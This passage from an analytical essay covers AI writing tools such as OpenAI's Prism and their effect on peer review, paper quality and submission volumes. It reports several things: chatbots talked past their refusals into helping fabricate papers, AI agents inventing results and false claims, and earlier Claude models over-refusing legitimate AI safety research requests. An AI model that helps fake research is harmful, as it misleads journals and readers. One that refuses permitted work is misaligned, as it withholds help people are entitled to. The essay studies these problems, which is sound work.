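In the launch-day thread, the Hacker News user Rperry2174 argued that making papers easier to write only moves the work to later stages "unless review itself becomes cheaper or better". Kuhle formalizes this argument in a model where unknown authors gain readers only if the effort of checking a paper falls by a larger proportion than the effort of writing one. For example, if AI halves the effort of writing, it has to more than halve the effort of checking.

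The invented journal shows how accurate a machine check would need to be. In the worst case, 112 weak papers get past the editors. A check that caught three-quarters of them without flagging any good ones would bring the number of good papers reviewed from about 10 back up to 23. About 12 of those would be by non-native speakers, more than before AI.

*Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article in *Management Science*, proposes building AI into the review process but says the design would need careful testing. Editors could instead reject more papers without sending them to reviewers. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a report of an editors' panel, one panellist who had done this acknowledged that strong work might not get a specialist's opinion.

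In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o referee papers from two 2024 finance conferences, then tracked which ones the top three finance journals published. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to get in, after allowing for the authors' reputations. All of the useful information came from the model's opinions on correctness and exposition, and none from its opinions on originality and importance. GPT-5 showed the same pattern.

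That supports having AI check the technical work and people judge importance, although both models are old by now and newer ones may judge importance better. The result on exposition is less reassuring, because AI writing tools improve exposition, and a referee that rewards it could easily overrate a polished paper. Publication in a top journal is also only a rough measure of whether a paper is right.

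Kuhle raises a different objection, that an AI referee may reject papers because their conclusions differ from its own. Suppose 100 careful papers address a question that the AI gets wrong, and 80 of them are right. The AI accepts the 20 wrong papers because they match its answer. If it accepts fewer than 20 of the 80 correct ones, most of the published papers will be wrong, even though no author used AI. Kuhle proposes keeping an unreviewed preprint server where the dissenting papers stay visible, but AI-generated papers could flood that server too.

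Reviewers can also use AI to avoid reviewing. In Hakobyan's model, once a chatbot can produce a plausible report, people who used to decline invitations start to accept them and submit the chatbot's report. The journal gets more reports but less real evaluation. Hakobyan finds that accepting a smaller share of papers in response only makes authors polish their papers more, because the reports no longer sort good papers from bad. The better response in the model is to accept somewhat more papers and spend money on catching reviewers who haven't read them.

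## Experiments on AI-written and AI-edited papers

### A fake experiment in 54 seconds

Raphael Wimmer used Prism to write up an imaginary experiment in 54 seconds, which is the most direct test of whether Prism would help with fraud. This one success shows that nothing in Prism reliably stopped an author from inventing a study, but not how often such requests would have succeeded or whether an editor would have believed the paper.

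The demonstration also doesn't compare Prism with an ordinary chatbot. To show that Prism made fraud easier, a study would need to have people fake the same paper with each tool, then compare the time they took and the results. The closest available comparison is a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher, *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* (2026). The researcher wanted an absurd paper that would look legitimate at first glance. Claude Opus 4.6 refused a few times, then complied after some persuasion. Prism might have needed less persuasion, but one attempt with each tool, using different models and different requests, isn't enough to tell.

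Even if Prism was a few minutes faster, that probably wouldn't matter much. Filling in a journal's submission form usually takes longer than 54 seconds, so writing was no longer the slow part of submitting a fake paper.

### Asking chatbots to help with fraud

Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher working in a personal capacity, and Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv, tested refusals more systematically. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*, a reprint of a Nature article from March 2026, reports that they gave 13 models five classes of request. The mildest came from amateurs who wanted somewhere to post their physics theories, and the worst from people openly planning fraud. Another LLM judged how much each answer helped.

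When the simulated user asked only once, GPT-5 refused or redirected every request. But when the user kept the conversation going with simple replies, every model helped with at least some requests. The Claude models resisted fraud best, while xAI's Grok and early versions of GPT did worst. In one case, Grok-4 wrote a machine-learning paper with invented results and introduced it as "completely fictional", a label the user could delete.

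An answer counted as help if it gave the user information for carrying out the plan, so the result doesn't mean that all 13 models wrote fake papers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a similar but stricter test, which counted only cases where a model began producing the content itself. Opus 4.6 did so for one of 90 prompts. Grok-3 did so for more than 30%, according to Scientific American.

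Both tests have ties to Anthropic, whose models came out best. Alemi works there, Claude Code designed and ran most of the first test, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge in the second. Anthropic separately checked whether its models score transcripts more leniently when they are labelled as Claude's. Opus 4.5 favoured them by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, so a biased judge probably doesn't explain a gap between 1% and 30%.

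A better reason for doubt is that the users were simulated. A real person can rephrase a request, argue, or start a new chat. Opus 4.6 produced content for one of the 90 prompts, but two months later the Virginia researcher talked it into writing a fake paper. The 90 prompts also included harmless ones from curious amateurs, so the rate for would-be fraudsters alone could be higher.

More basically, refusals depend on users revealing what they are doing. If a chemist gives Prism a table of results and asks for a write-up, the model has no way to check whether anyone ran the experiment. It could refuse more often, but researchers have good reasons to ask for made-up data, such as testing a statistical program or setting an exercise for students. According to Anthropic, earlier Claude models refused around 60% of a set of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, often because the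 wording resembled an attempt at misuse, and Opus 4.6 still refused 14%.

### False claims in reconstructed papers

Most people who write papers with an LLM have presumably done some research and need to know whether the model will describe it correctly. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 recent papers from leading AI conferences. The researchers removed the text and asked AI agents to write the papers again. For each paper, the agent got a summary (463 words on average), the figures and tables, the bibliography, the section headings and, where available, the code. The researchers then compared the new paper with the original.

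They scored each new version on presentation and accuracy. For presentation, they listed the points each section should make, and GPT-5.4 rated from 1 to 5 how well the new version covered them. This measures whether the paper explains what it should, more than whether the prose is elegant. For accuracy, GPT-5.4 extracted every checkable claim and looked for conflicts with the original. A second AI agent then rechecked those conflicts against the original text, tables and code. The counts below include only major errors, such as wrong numbers, invented results and misdescribed methods.

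| Agent and model | Presentation score (1–5) | Major false claims per paper | Invalid citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 3.26 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 3.59 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 3.49 | 12.0 | 3.5 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 3.86 | 10.4 | 0.2 |
| Team of Claude agents, Sonnet 4.6 | 3.82 | 9.8 | 0.2 |

Miyai and colleagues see a trade-off between presentation and accuracy, because Claude Code wrote the better-presented papers and Codex wrote the more accurate ones. I don't think five set-ups are enough to establish a trade-off.

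On both measures, Codex with GPT-5.4 beat Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and each company's newer model beat its older one.

With Sonnet 4.6, about eight of the ten false claims were in the methods and experiments sections, and one was in the abstract or introduction. An editor who judges a paper by its opening pages would therefore miss nearly all of them. This fits Glyn Moody's worry in Techdirt that AI-written papers would no longer show visible signs of trouble.

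Miyai and colleagues checked 97 of the flagged claims by hand and found that 96% were false. Nobody counted the errors that the process missed, and the process excluded unsupported additions that didn't contradict the original, so the true number of unreliable statements is probably higher. The presentation scores are a rougher measure. Three experienced reviewers compared 72 pairs of papers, and their preferences correlated with the scores at 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

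On a subset of 12 papers, the researchers gave the agent a summary of about 1,500 words instead of the short one. Sonnet 4.6's false claims fell from 9.8 per paper to 2.3, and its presentation score rose from 3.83 to 4.17. A researcher who gives Prism a detailed draft to improve will therefore probably get fewer false claims than one who gives it some tables and an outline.

Miyai and colleagues didn't test Prism, but its models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3, fall between the two GPT models in the table, and its error rate may have too. Even three major false claims are too many to publish. But authors who did the work can recognise a wrong number or a method they never used if they read the draft carefully. The test is of little use for studying fraud, because when an experiment is imaginary, there is no real work for the paper to contradict.

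It also provides little evidence about invented references, because the agents received a ready-made bibliography, which removed the step where a model is most likely to make something up.

### An AI-written paper that passed review

In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI tested how AI-written papers would fare with human reviewers. Its system, the AI Scientist-v2, proposed ideas, wrote and ran the code, analysed the results and wrote the papers. The team picked three to submit to a workshop at ICLR. The organisers had agreed to this, and reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

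One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, high enough for acceptance. It reported that a method for improving neural networks hadn't worked, which suited a workshop devoted to negative results. The team withdrew it before publication, as they had arranged with the organisers.

Getting one paper accepted was a real achievement for the time, but the workshop's standards were low. Sakana put acceptance rates at such workshops at 60 to 70%, against 20 to 30% for the main conferences. At the workshop rate, about two of three typical submissions would be accepted. Sakana had one accepted out of three, and its staff had selected those three as the most promising. The team judged that none of them was good enough for ICLR's main conference. They also found embarrassing citation errors, including one that credited a well-known type of neural network to the wrong author.

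The experiment shows that a machine-written paper could get past human reviewers in 2025, at least at a workshop. Three papers are too few to estimate how often that would happen, and the models that wrote them are now far out of date.

AI reviewers may be easier to fool. Miyai and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which AI reviewers tended to give higher scores to papers with more severe fabrications. An author can make a fabricated result as impressive as they want, and a reviewer who sees only the paper may score it higher as a result. Journals that hope to use AI referees to handle extra submissions would need to test those referees on fabricated papers first.

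### What polish does by itself

All these experiments mix writing quality with research quality. In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) separated the two by changing only the writing. They collected 30 papers from 22 economics PhD students in New Zealand, only four of whom were native English speakers. Two professional editors spent about six hours in total on each paper, mostly on the title, abstract and introduction. The students checked that the edits hadn't changed the meaning.

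Thirty economists then each judged five original papers and edited versions of five others. They didn't know that anyone had edited the papers, and only six guessed that the study was about writing. A separate group of 18 writing experts confirmed that the editing had worked, rating the edited versions 1.2 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10.

The economists rated the edited papers 0.4 points higher for overall quality on the same scale. Their stated chance of accepting a paper for a conference rose by 8.4 percentage points, from about 59%. They also thought that an edited paper was 4 percentage points more likely to be published in a good journal. The probability that they would desk-reject it fell by about 5 percentage points, from 48%, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

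Editing seemed to help badly written papers more. Their chance of conference acceptance rose by 11 points, compared with 6 for well-written papers, though the sample was too small to be confident about the difference.

These effects are large enough to matter to an author, but much smaller than those in the invented journal described earlier, where polish raised a weak paper's chance of getting past the editors from 30% to 80%. If polish instead added 11 percentage points to every paper's chance, good or weak, about 27 good papers and 29 weak ones would get past the editors. The journal would then review about 22 good papers instead of 24, which is a modest loss, as long as the number of submissions stayed the same.

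The experiment may understate what an LLM can do, since an LLM can rewrite the entire paper and add arguments the author never thought of. It may also overstate the effect on a full peer review. The economists spent a median of four and a half minutes on each paper and made no real decisions, so the result applies best to desk rejections and conference selection. The theory of signals depends on whether polish helps weak papers as much as good ones, but Feld and colleagues didn't separate strong research from weak, so that question remains open.

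An older experiment suggested the opposite. In 1980, J. Scott Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers to make them easier or harder to read, and experts tended to prefer the harder versions. Feld and colleagues give good reasons to trust their result more, including a larger sample and the use of professional editors. But reviewers in different fields and decades may prefer different kinds of prose, and an LLM can write whichever kind they prefer.

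### When the AI-written paper is right

Many complaints about Prism assume that AI-written papers will be poor, which was a reasonable guess about most of them in early 2026, but some later ones are outstanding. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles a famous question in mathematics. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains the background.

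Spinning a globe moves almost every point but leaves the axis in place. The axis is an example of an invariant subspace, a part of a space that a transformation keeps within itself. In a space with finitely many complex dimensions (two or more), every linear transformation has an invariant subspace besides the trivial ones, the zero point and the whole space. The invariant subspace problem is whether this remains true in a Hilbert space, a kind of infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, for linear transformations that stretch lengths by no more than some fixed factor. Claude's paper proves that it doesn't, by constructing a transformation with no nontrivial invariant subspace.

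The proof also comes in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran three separate proof checkers, all of which accepted it. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had been asking about. When they removed a necessary condition, which makes the statement false, Lean rejected the proof. The result contradicts two 2023 preprints, by Per Enflo and Charles Neville.

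A reader can accept this proof without trusting Claude, because everything that makes it true is in the file. The reader still has to trust the checking software and the match between the formal statement and the original question, but other people can inspect both. With an experimental paper, a computer can check the arithmetic and perhaps notice suspicious numbers, but the paper's truth depends on what happened in a laboratory. Wimmer's experiment was imaginary, yet its statistics could have been flawless. To check the experiment, someone would need the raw data, evidence of where the data came from, or a repeat of the experiment.

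Mathematicians also used to rely on people to check their proofs. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *Historias de la IA* (2026) compares the proof assistant Lean to Nick Katz, who checked Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Katz went through the argument with Wiles before Wiles announced it in 1993, but missed a serious gap. He found it that summer while refereeing the paper, and Wiles took about another year to repair the proof with Richard Taylor's help.

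Good AI mathematics can also be badly written. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", a way of describing it with complex numbers that people had sought since 1947. He posted a nearly 100-page paper, written using Claude. The Stanford mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid called it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", according to Kakaes in the Quanta Magazine column *Transformation*. Alpöge agreed. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI later proved a version of the statement formally. An editor who judged the paper by its presentation might have rejected a major result.

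These examples are weak evidence about the typical paper from a Prism user. An internal research model at Anthropic produced the invariant subspace proof, and the company's researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation. Anthropic also says that Claude found a new result in number theory, had other agents look for counterexamples and prove it again from scratch, and downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had found it before. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the work, and two of the company's mathematicians examined it. The accounting student who sent JBorrow a cosmology paper probably didn't run checks like these or have an expert review the paper.

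Formal checking would also save reviewers less work than it might seem. Abouzaid told Kakaes that the formal proof made mathematicians confident about the six-dimensional sphere, but that they had only just begun working to understand Alpöge's argument. A journal also has to decide whether a theorem is new and interesting enough to publish, and Lean accepts any correctly proved theorem, even a trivial one.

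## What text analysis shows about output and quality

Experiments can test how an LLM affects a paper, but researchers have to study existing papers to learn how LLMs have changed the scientific literature. Few authors say which sentences a chatbot wrote, so researchers look for traces of LLMs in the wording and compare papers that have them with papers that don't.

The best-known attempt is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, which Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) published in *Science* about six weeks before Prism's launch. Gizmodo cited this Berkeley and Cornell study in its attack on Prism. The team collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024: 1.2 million from arXiv, 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology), and 676,000 from SSRN (mainly the social sciences and law).

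### Finding the traces

The detection method comes from *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). For each preprint server, Kusumegi and colleagues took 2,000 abstracts a month from January to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They counted how often each word appeared in the human sentences and in the rewritten ones.

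Suppose "underscore" appears in one of every 1,000 human sentences and in 20 of every 1,000 LLM-rewritten ones (invented numbers). A single "underscore" is weak evidence, but a computer can combine the evidence from all the words in an abstract to estimate what share of its sentences an LLM altered. The team counted a paper as LLM-assisted if that estimate was above 10%. Many abstracts have fewer than ten sentences, so one altered sentence could be enough to meet that threshold.

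Liang and colleagues designed the method to estimate how much LLM text a large collection contains. Many of the errors on single papers cancel out across a collection, so judging one abstract is harder. On a sample of arXiv papers, the estimates correlated at 0.64 with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector. The correlation with a third detector was only 0.15 to 0.30, depending on the preprint server.

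The estimates also depend on which model does the rewriting. When the team used Meta's Llama 2 or an older version of GPT-3.5, the scores were higher, and they had to raise the cut-off from 10% to 30%. The method also misses authors who used an LLM outside the abstract or heavily edited its output.

### More papers from the same people

To measure output, Kusumegi and colleagues followed authors who had posted at least four preprints between 2018 and 2021. They counted an author as an LLM adopter from the month of the first paper that the detector flagged. They compared each adopter's monthly output before and after that date, then subtracted the change among authors whose papers the detector never flagged. This removes the effect of anything that changed both groups' output equally. They left out the main AI subfields, which were growing rapidly anyway, and the month of adoption, when every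 adopter posted a paper by definition.

Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN relative to the comparison group. In a simpler version of the analysis, the gain was 0.83, 0.66 and 0.55 extra papers a year respectively, or one more paper every 14 to 22 months. The average author in the sample had posted about two papers in 2022. An increase of this size would put serious pressure on reviewers if most of a field adopted LLMs, but it is far from mass production by any one author.

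The study doesn't show that LLMs caused all of this increase. Authors have to post a paper before the detector can flag them, so anyone who left research in 2023 or had a slow year is more likely to be in the comparison group. An author who posts five papers also has five chances to be flagged. Both problems exaggerate the effect of LLMs on productivity. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the date of adoption may depend on productivity, and that authors who chose to use LLMs may differ from those who didn't.

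Detection errors can shrink the measured gains, because LLM users the detector misses are counted in the comparison group and raise its output. When the team counted only papers with an estimate above 50%, the gains fell to 20.1%, 15.8% and 42.5%. When they dropped every author with an ambiguous paper, the gains rose to 37.5%, 63.7% and 71.9%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but it was positive in every version and in all 86 arXiv fields with at least 200 authors.

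The study counts every co-author of a flagged paper as an adopter, even if only one of them used a chatbot. The team checked whether this affected the results on bioRxiv, where many papers state what each author did. The results were similar when the team counted only adopters who had helped write their first flagged paper.

The gains were largest for researchers who probably find it hardest to write in English:

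| Authors | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 43.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

The 43.0% is doubtful, because the study's supplement gives 37.7% for that group and 43.0% for authors with East Asian names anywhere. Names are also a crude guide to native language. The software that sorted them was right about 85% of the time, and someone named Chen may have grown up in Toronto speaking English. Such errors mix native and non-native speakers within the groups, so the true difference between them may be larger.

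These results support the critics' claim that easier writing leads to more papers, at least for people who were already publishing. They don't cover newcomers, such as the accounting student who sent JBorrow a cosmology paper, because everyone in the sample had posted four papers before ChatGPT existed.

### When complex writing became a bad sign

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether good writing still indicated good research. They measured the complexity of each abstract with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is lower for text with longer sentences and more syllables per word. Adding a tenth of a syllable per word lowers the score about as much as adding eight words to every sentence. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether each preprint posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

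Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of an LLM, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. The same reversal appeared when the team measured only syllables per word or counted promotional language. It was much weaker for sentence length, so the change is mostly in vocabulary. This fits *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey of 21.36 million abstracts, which found that in 2024 words became more complex while sentences became simpler.

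Publication is a slow and noisy measure, so the team repeated the test on 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 ICLR conference and found the same pattern. ICLR publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects, which gave the team 28,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

The differences were small, however. On arXiv, after allowing for field and month, an abstract 25 points harder to read was associated with a chance of publication roughly one percentage point higher for unassisted papers and about one point lower for assisted papers. At ICLR, the same difference in readability was associated with review scores about an eighth of a point higher for unassisted papers and less than a tenth of a point lower for assisted ones.

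The study's main result is how publication varies with writing complexity within the LLM-assisted and unassisted groups. At ICLR, the two groups' trends cross at a reading score of about 30, which is already difficult text. Reviewers rated assisted papers slightly higher than unassisted ones among papers easier to read than that, and lower among harder papers. Which group does better overall depends on how many papers fall on each side of the crossing. Some readers nonetheless took the study to mean that LLM-assisted papers do worse overall. beSpacific's *LLMs’ impact on science* reposted a news summary which said that after researchers started using AI, the publication rate of their papers "has dropped".

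Kusumegi and colleagues encouraged the misreading somewhat by writing that complex LLM-generated language "often disguises weak scientific contributions". Their data also fit a simpler explanation. Authors who let an LLM rewrite everything probably get more complex abstracts than authors who ask it to fix a few sentences. If people with weaker papers rely on LLMs more, complexity will correlate with rejection even if the prose misleads nobody.

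The result also only partly supports Glyn Moody's worry that polish makes weak papers look strong. If reviewers turned down the complex assisted papers more often, the polish wasn't fooling them. But the study can't detect the cases that worry critics most, bad papers that did fool their reviewers, because it uses publication as the measure of quality and would count those papers as successes.

Another problem is that the preprints had unequal time to get published. One posted in January 2023 had 17 months, but one posted in May 2024 had only a few weeks. LLM use was growing throughout, so assisted papers tended to have less time. Controlling for posting month and field reduced the downward slope for assisted papers on arXiv by more than three-quarters. The ICLR test avoids this problem because all submissions had the same deadline.

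Those ICLR authors submitted their papers in September 2023, and the latest preprints date from June 2024. Prism's models came about two years later and write much better. Kusumegi and colleagues expect newer models to have far larger effects but leave open whether those effects will go in the same direction.

### Nearly nine papers in ten

By the time Prism appeared, LLM-assisted writing was already normal in biomedicine. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimated that LLMs had left traces in 89% of open-access biomedical papers by December 2025, up from 19% for 2023 as a whole.

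They analysed 1,194,287 papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. They used a list of 379 words that became suspiciously common after ChatGPT, rather than text rewritten by an LLM. Some of the words are fancy, such as "delves", and others are ordinary, such as "these" and "potential". For each word, they extended the trend from 2018 to 2022 to estimate how many papers would have used it without LLMs.

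Take the word "these" as an example. On the old trend, 33% of abstracts in December 2025 should have contained it, but 50% did, so LLMs must have added it to at least 17% of abstracts. This underestimates LLM use, because an LLM may also have edited some of the 33% that would have contained the word anyway. An LLM could add the word only to the other 67%, and 17 out of 67 is about 25%. In general, if *q* is the share of papers that contain a word and *p* is the share expected without LLMs, at least (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*) of the papers are LLM-assisted.

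That is still a minimum, because an LLM can edit an abstract without adding "these". Holzwarth and colleagues therefore looked for papers containing at least one word from a large set. The minimum gets close to the true figure when the set is large enough that almost every LLM-edited paper contains one of its words, but if the set is too large, almost every human paper does too and the estimate becomes unstable. They tried 19 sets of different sizes and kept the one that gave the highest stable estimate.

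This explains why their estimate is so much higher than earlier ones. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), from the same group, could only estimate minimums. Its method gives about 14% for 2024 abstracts, while the new method gives 31%. Studies that compare papers with text from a chosen LLM have a different weakness. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two such studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024, which got 18% and 35% because they used different prompts and models.

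The new method depends heavily on its forecast of how people would have written without LLMs. For all of 2025, 95% of papers contained at least one word from a chosen set, when the old trend implied about 84%, which gives an estimate of just under 70%. If people had picked up some of these words from reading chatbot prose, so that 90% of papers would have contained one without direct help from an LLM, the estimate would fall to 50%. The team tested the method on simulated papers and got within two percentage points of the right answer, but the simulation took the human rate as known, so it didn't test the forecast.

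People may also have started avoiding the giveaway words, which would make the estimate too low. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that use of "delve" peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is stronger, but they note that surveys of researchers also report widespread use.

The method behind the 89% measures how many papers contain a listed word, not how much of each paper an LLM wrote, so the figure doesn't mean that LLMs wrote 89% of biomedical papers. One listed word anywhere in a paper is enough, and the median paper in the collection is about 5,000 words long. If a doctor writes her own paper and asks a chatbot to correct one paragraph, and the chatbot changes "shows" to "underscores", the method can't distinguish her paper from one that a chatbot invented from start to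 finish.

To compare sections fairly, the team took a random 255-word passage from each. In December 2025, they found traces of LLMs in 68% of passages from discussion sections but only 32% of those from methods sections. Authors seem to use LLMs more to interpret their results than to record what they did. This is mildly reassuring because Miyai and colleagues found that AI agents made most of their false claims in the methods and experiments sections.

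The 2025 estimates varied widely by country: 85% for South Korea, 82% for China, 80% for Taiwan, 39% for the United States and 28% for the United Kingdom. The combined estimate was 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for the rest of the world. Some of these figures are probably too low, because the team used one set of words for every country. In 2022, papers from the English-speaking countries used the listed words more often than other papers did (92% against 79%). By 2025 that gap had almost closed (96% against 95%).

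In 2022, an editor could learn something about how careful an author was from this vocabulary, though it partly reflected the author's first language. By 2025, it was almost useless as a sign of either.

These numbers weaken the case against Prism in particular. It came out the month after the December 2025 estimate, so it can't have contributed to the 89%, and few biomedical authors had much left to gain from another chatbot. Prism is a LaTeX editor, and its natural users were in other fields. Bekkerman and colleagues found the strongest vocabulary changes in computer science, smaller ones in physics and almost none in mathematics, where Prism had more room to bring in new users. But vocabulary analysis only detects changes in prose, so it would miss an LLM used to fix equations.

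### Wider reading, narrower research

Kusumegi and colleagues' findings contradict the fear that AI will push everyone towards the same famous papers. After adopting LLMs, authors cited 11.9% more books than the comparison group did. Their references were also about four and a half months newer and had slightly fewer citations of their own. These figures don't measure whether AI will push everyone towards the same topics, which is a related fear.

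The team found something similar in a log of 246 million visits to arXiv. After Microsoft added GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, the number of books opened by people who arrived from Bing rose by 26.3% relative to the number opened by people who arrived from Google.

However, when the team compared assisted and unassisted papers with the same first or last author, the difference in books was small enough to be due to chance. The gap in the age of references also shrank by more than half, but in most of these comparisons it was still too large to be due to chance. A wider bibliography also isn't always better. In CEP's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), co-author Mathijs de Vaan explained that the team had counted only citations they could confirm as real. The study therefore gives no evidence on invented references, or on ai_critic's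 complaint about authors who cite papers they haven't read.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Nature*) seems to contradict this. The study found 310,957 papers that used AI among 41.3 million in six natural sciences, going back to 1980, or 0.75%. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But as a group, the AI papers covered a narrower range of topics.

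To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a language model to place every paper on a map with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. In equal-sized samples, AI papers spread 4.63% less across the map than other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular problem without building on each other's work. Hao and colleagues also found that AI research concentrates where there is plenty of data.

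Both studies can be right, because they measured different uses of AI. Hao and colleagues looked for AI as a research method, such as a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Most of their papers predate ChatGPT, and one of the most common methods they counted as AI was principal component analysis, a statistical technique older than electronic computers. If a biologist counted cells by hand and used Prism to polish the write-up, they would not classify the result as an AI paper.

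The two studies also measured different kinds of breadth, one in the works that papers cite and the other in the research itself. Ten chemists who all used to cite the same five famous articles might each ask a chatbot for reading suggestions and start citing different obscure books. If all ten also switched to the same large dataset, their research would become more alike even as their bibliographies became more varied.

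The 4.63% narrowing comes from comparing AI papers with other papers. AI papers are only 0.75% of the total, so they can't have narrowed science as a whole by nearly that much. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that AI-based research scored higher on measures of novelty as well as on citations, although the benefit depended on how researchers used the AI. None of this is good evidence about Prism, at least as it was before the March 2026 update that let it analyse data.

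### Quality after the early models

In the newest large study, from November 2026, Bekkerman and colleagues analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, and the health and life sciences. The 2015 start matters because many changes blamed on LLMs began years before ChatGPT.

Vocabulary changed after 2022. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became significantly more frequent and 199, including "good" and "happen", became significantly less frequent. But the variety of words within papers showed no clear break, and papers kept using more technical terms, as they had since 2015. Topics in computer science had been growing more alike throughout the period, and if anything the trend slowed slightly. In the health and life sciences, topics seemed to converge sharply after 2022, mostly because the software counted journals' standardised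 wording as similarity in topic. Most of the convergence disappeared when the team removed 105 stock phrases from licences, data statements and lists of author contributions.

Bekkerman and colleagues conclude that LLMs had not yet broadly changed scientific writing, which counts against the gloomier predictions of general decline. This finding is weaker evidence about slop, because all of these measures are averages. If one paper in twenty had become worthless in 2025, the averages would hardly have moved, especially if the worthless papers used the right technical terms. A paper reporting a fabricated experiment can still have a rich vocabulary and a normal number of tables. The data also stop just before Prism's launch.

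Editors' judgements are more informative about quality, and one journal has published data on them. *Organization Science*, a management journal, analysed nearly 7,000 manuscripts (Thiel, 2026, *Think differently*). Its AI task force estimated how much of each text was AI-generated and compared this with the editors' decisions. *Using LLMs to help you write papers doesn’t help you get them published* (Carrigan) reports that the desk rejection rate was nearly 30 percentage points higher when the AI share was above 30%. This was a relative increase of 60 to 80%, which implies a rise from roughly 40 or 50% to 70 or 80%. Editors invited only 3.2% of manuscripts with more than 70% AI text to revise and resubmit, less than a third of the rate for papers with little AI text.

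At Organization Science, unlike in the study by Kusumegi and colleagues, the heavily assisted papers clearly did worse overall. The task force thinks editors mostly rejected them without recognising the writing as AI-generated. In *More Versus Better, Part III*, it also describes the AI-generated text as lower in quality than human writing. So at this journal, at least, AI produced more weak papers for editors to spend time rejecting, rather than making weak papers look strong. This is much closer to JBorrow's complaint than to Moody's.

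The comparison can't show what AI did to any given paper. People who have a chatbot write most of a manuscript may have had less to say, and their papers might have failed even if they had written them themselves. Thiel, a professor at the French business school EDHEC, argues that AI isn't the root of every problem in academic publishing and could remove some old barriers if people use it well. The comparison also covers only one management journal, which may be unusual because its papers depend on long verbal arguments, where a chatbot's vagueness is easier to notice than in a paper full of equations.

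Papers with lighter use, between 15% and 30% AI text, however, did slightly better than the rest, as would happen if authors used a chatbot to tidy up real research. Prism could serve authors with or without real research, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of its users were in each group.

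## Submission counts and the rules meant to limit them

Machine-learning conferences have the clearest records of a flood of papers, and their submission deadlines show how much of it Prism could have caused. ICML, one of the three largest conferences along with NeurIPS and ICLR, received 24,661 papers for 2026 (ICML, 2026). That was just over twice the 12,107 that the encyclopedia entry *International Conference on Machine Learning* gives for 2025.

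Prism had almost nothing to do with this increase. ICML required an abstract by 23 January 2026 and the full paper by 28 January, and OpenAI launched Prism on 27 January. All of the authors had therefore submitted abstracts before they could use Prism, which at most helped a few of them finish their papers on the last day.

The timing fits better for ICLR's 2027 conference, whose author guidelines set a deadline in September 2026, nearly eight months after the launch. In October, the computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026) posted that the conference had received 60,000 papers, about three times the 19,525 that ICLR (2026) counted for the previous one. His figure is second-hand, and he attached a screenshot of a post in which another researcher said that ICLR 2027 had received more papers than all the earlier conferences combined. The screenshot also shows a figure of 55,972, which is probably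 that combined total, so 60,000 is plausible.

NeurIPS has the longest record of submission counts. The table uses totals from Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics* and, for 2025, from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

| Conference | First count | Last count | Growth per year | Prism available before the last deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
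| NeurIPS, 2017 to 2020 | 3,240 | 9,467 | 43% | No |
| NeurIPS, 2020 to 2022 | 9,467 | 10,411 | 5% | No |
| NeurIPS, 2022 to 2025 | 10,411 | 21,575 | 27% | No |
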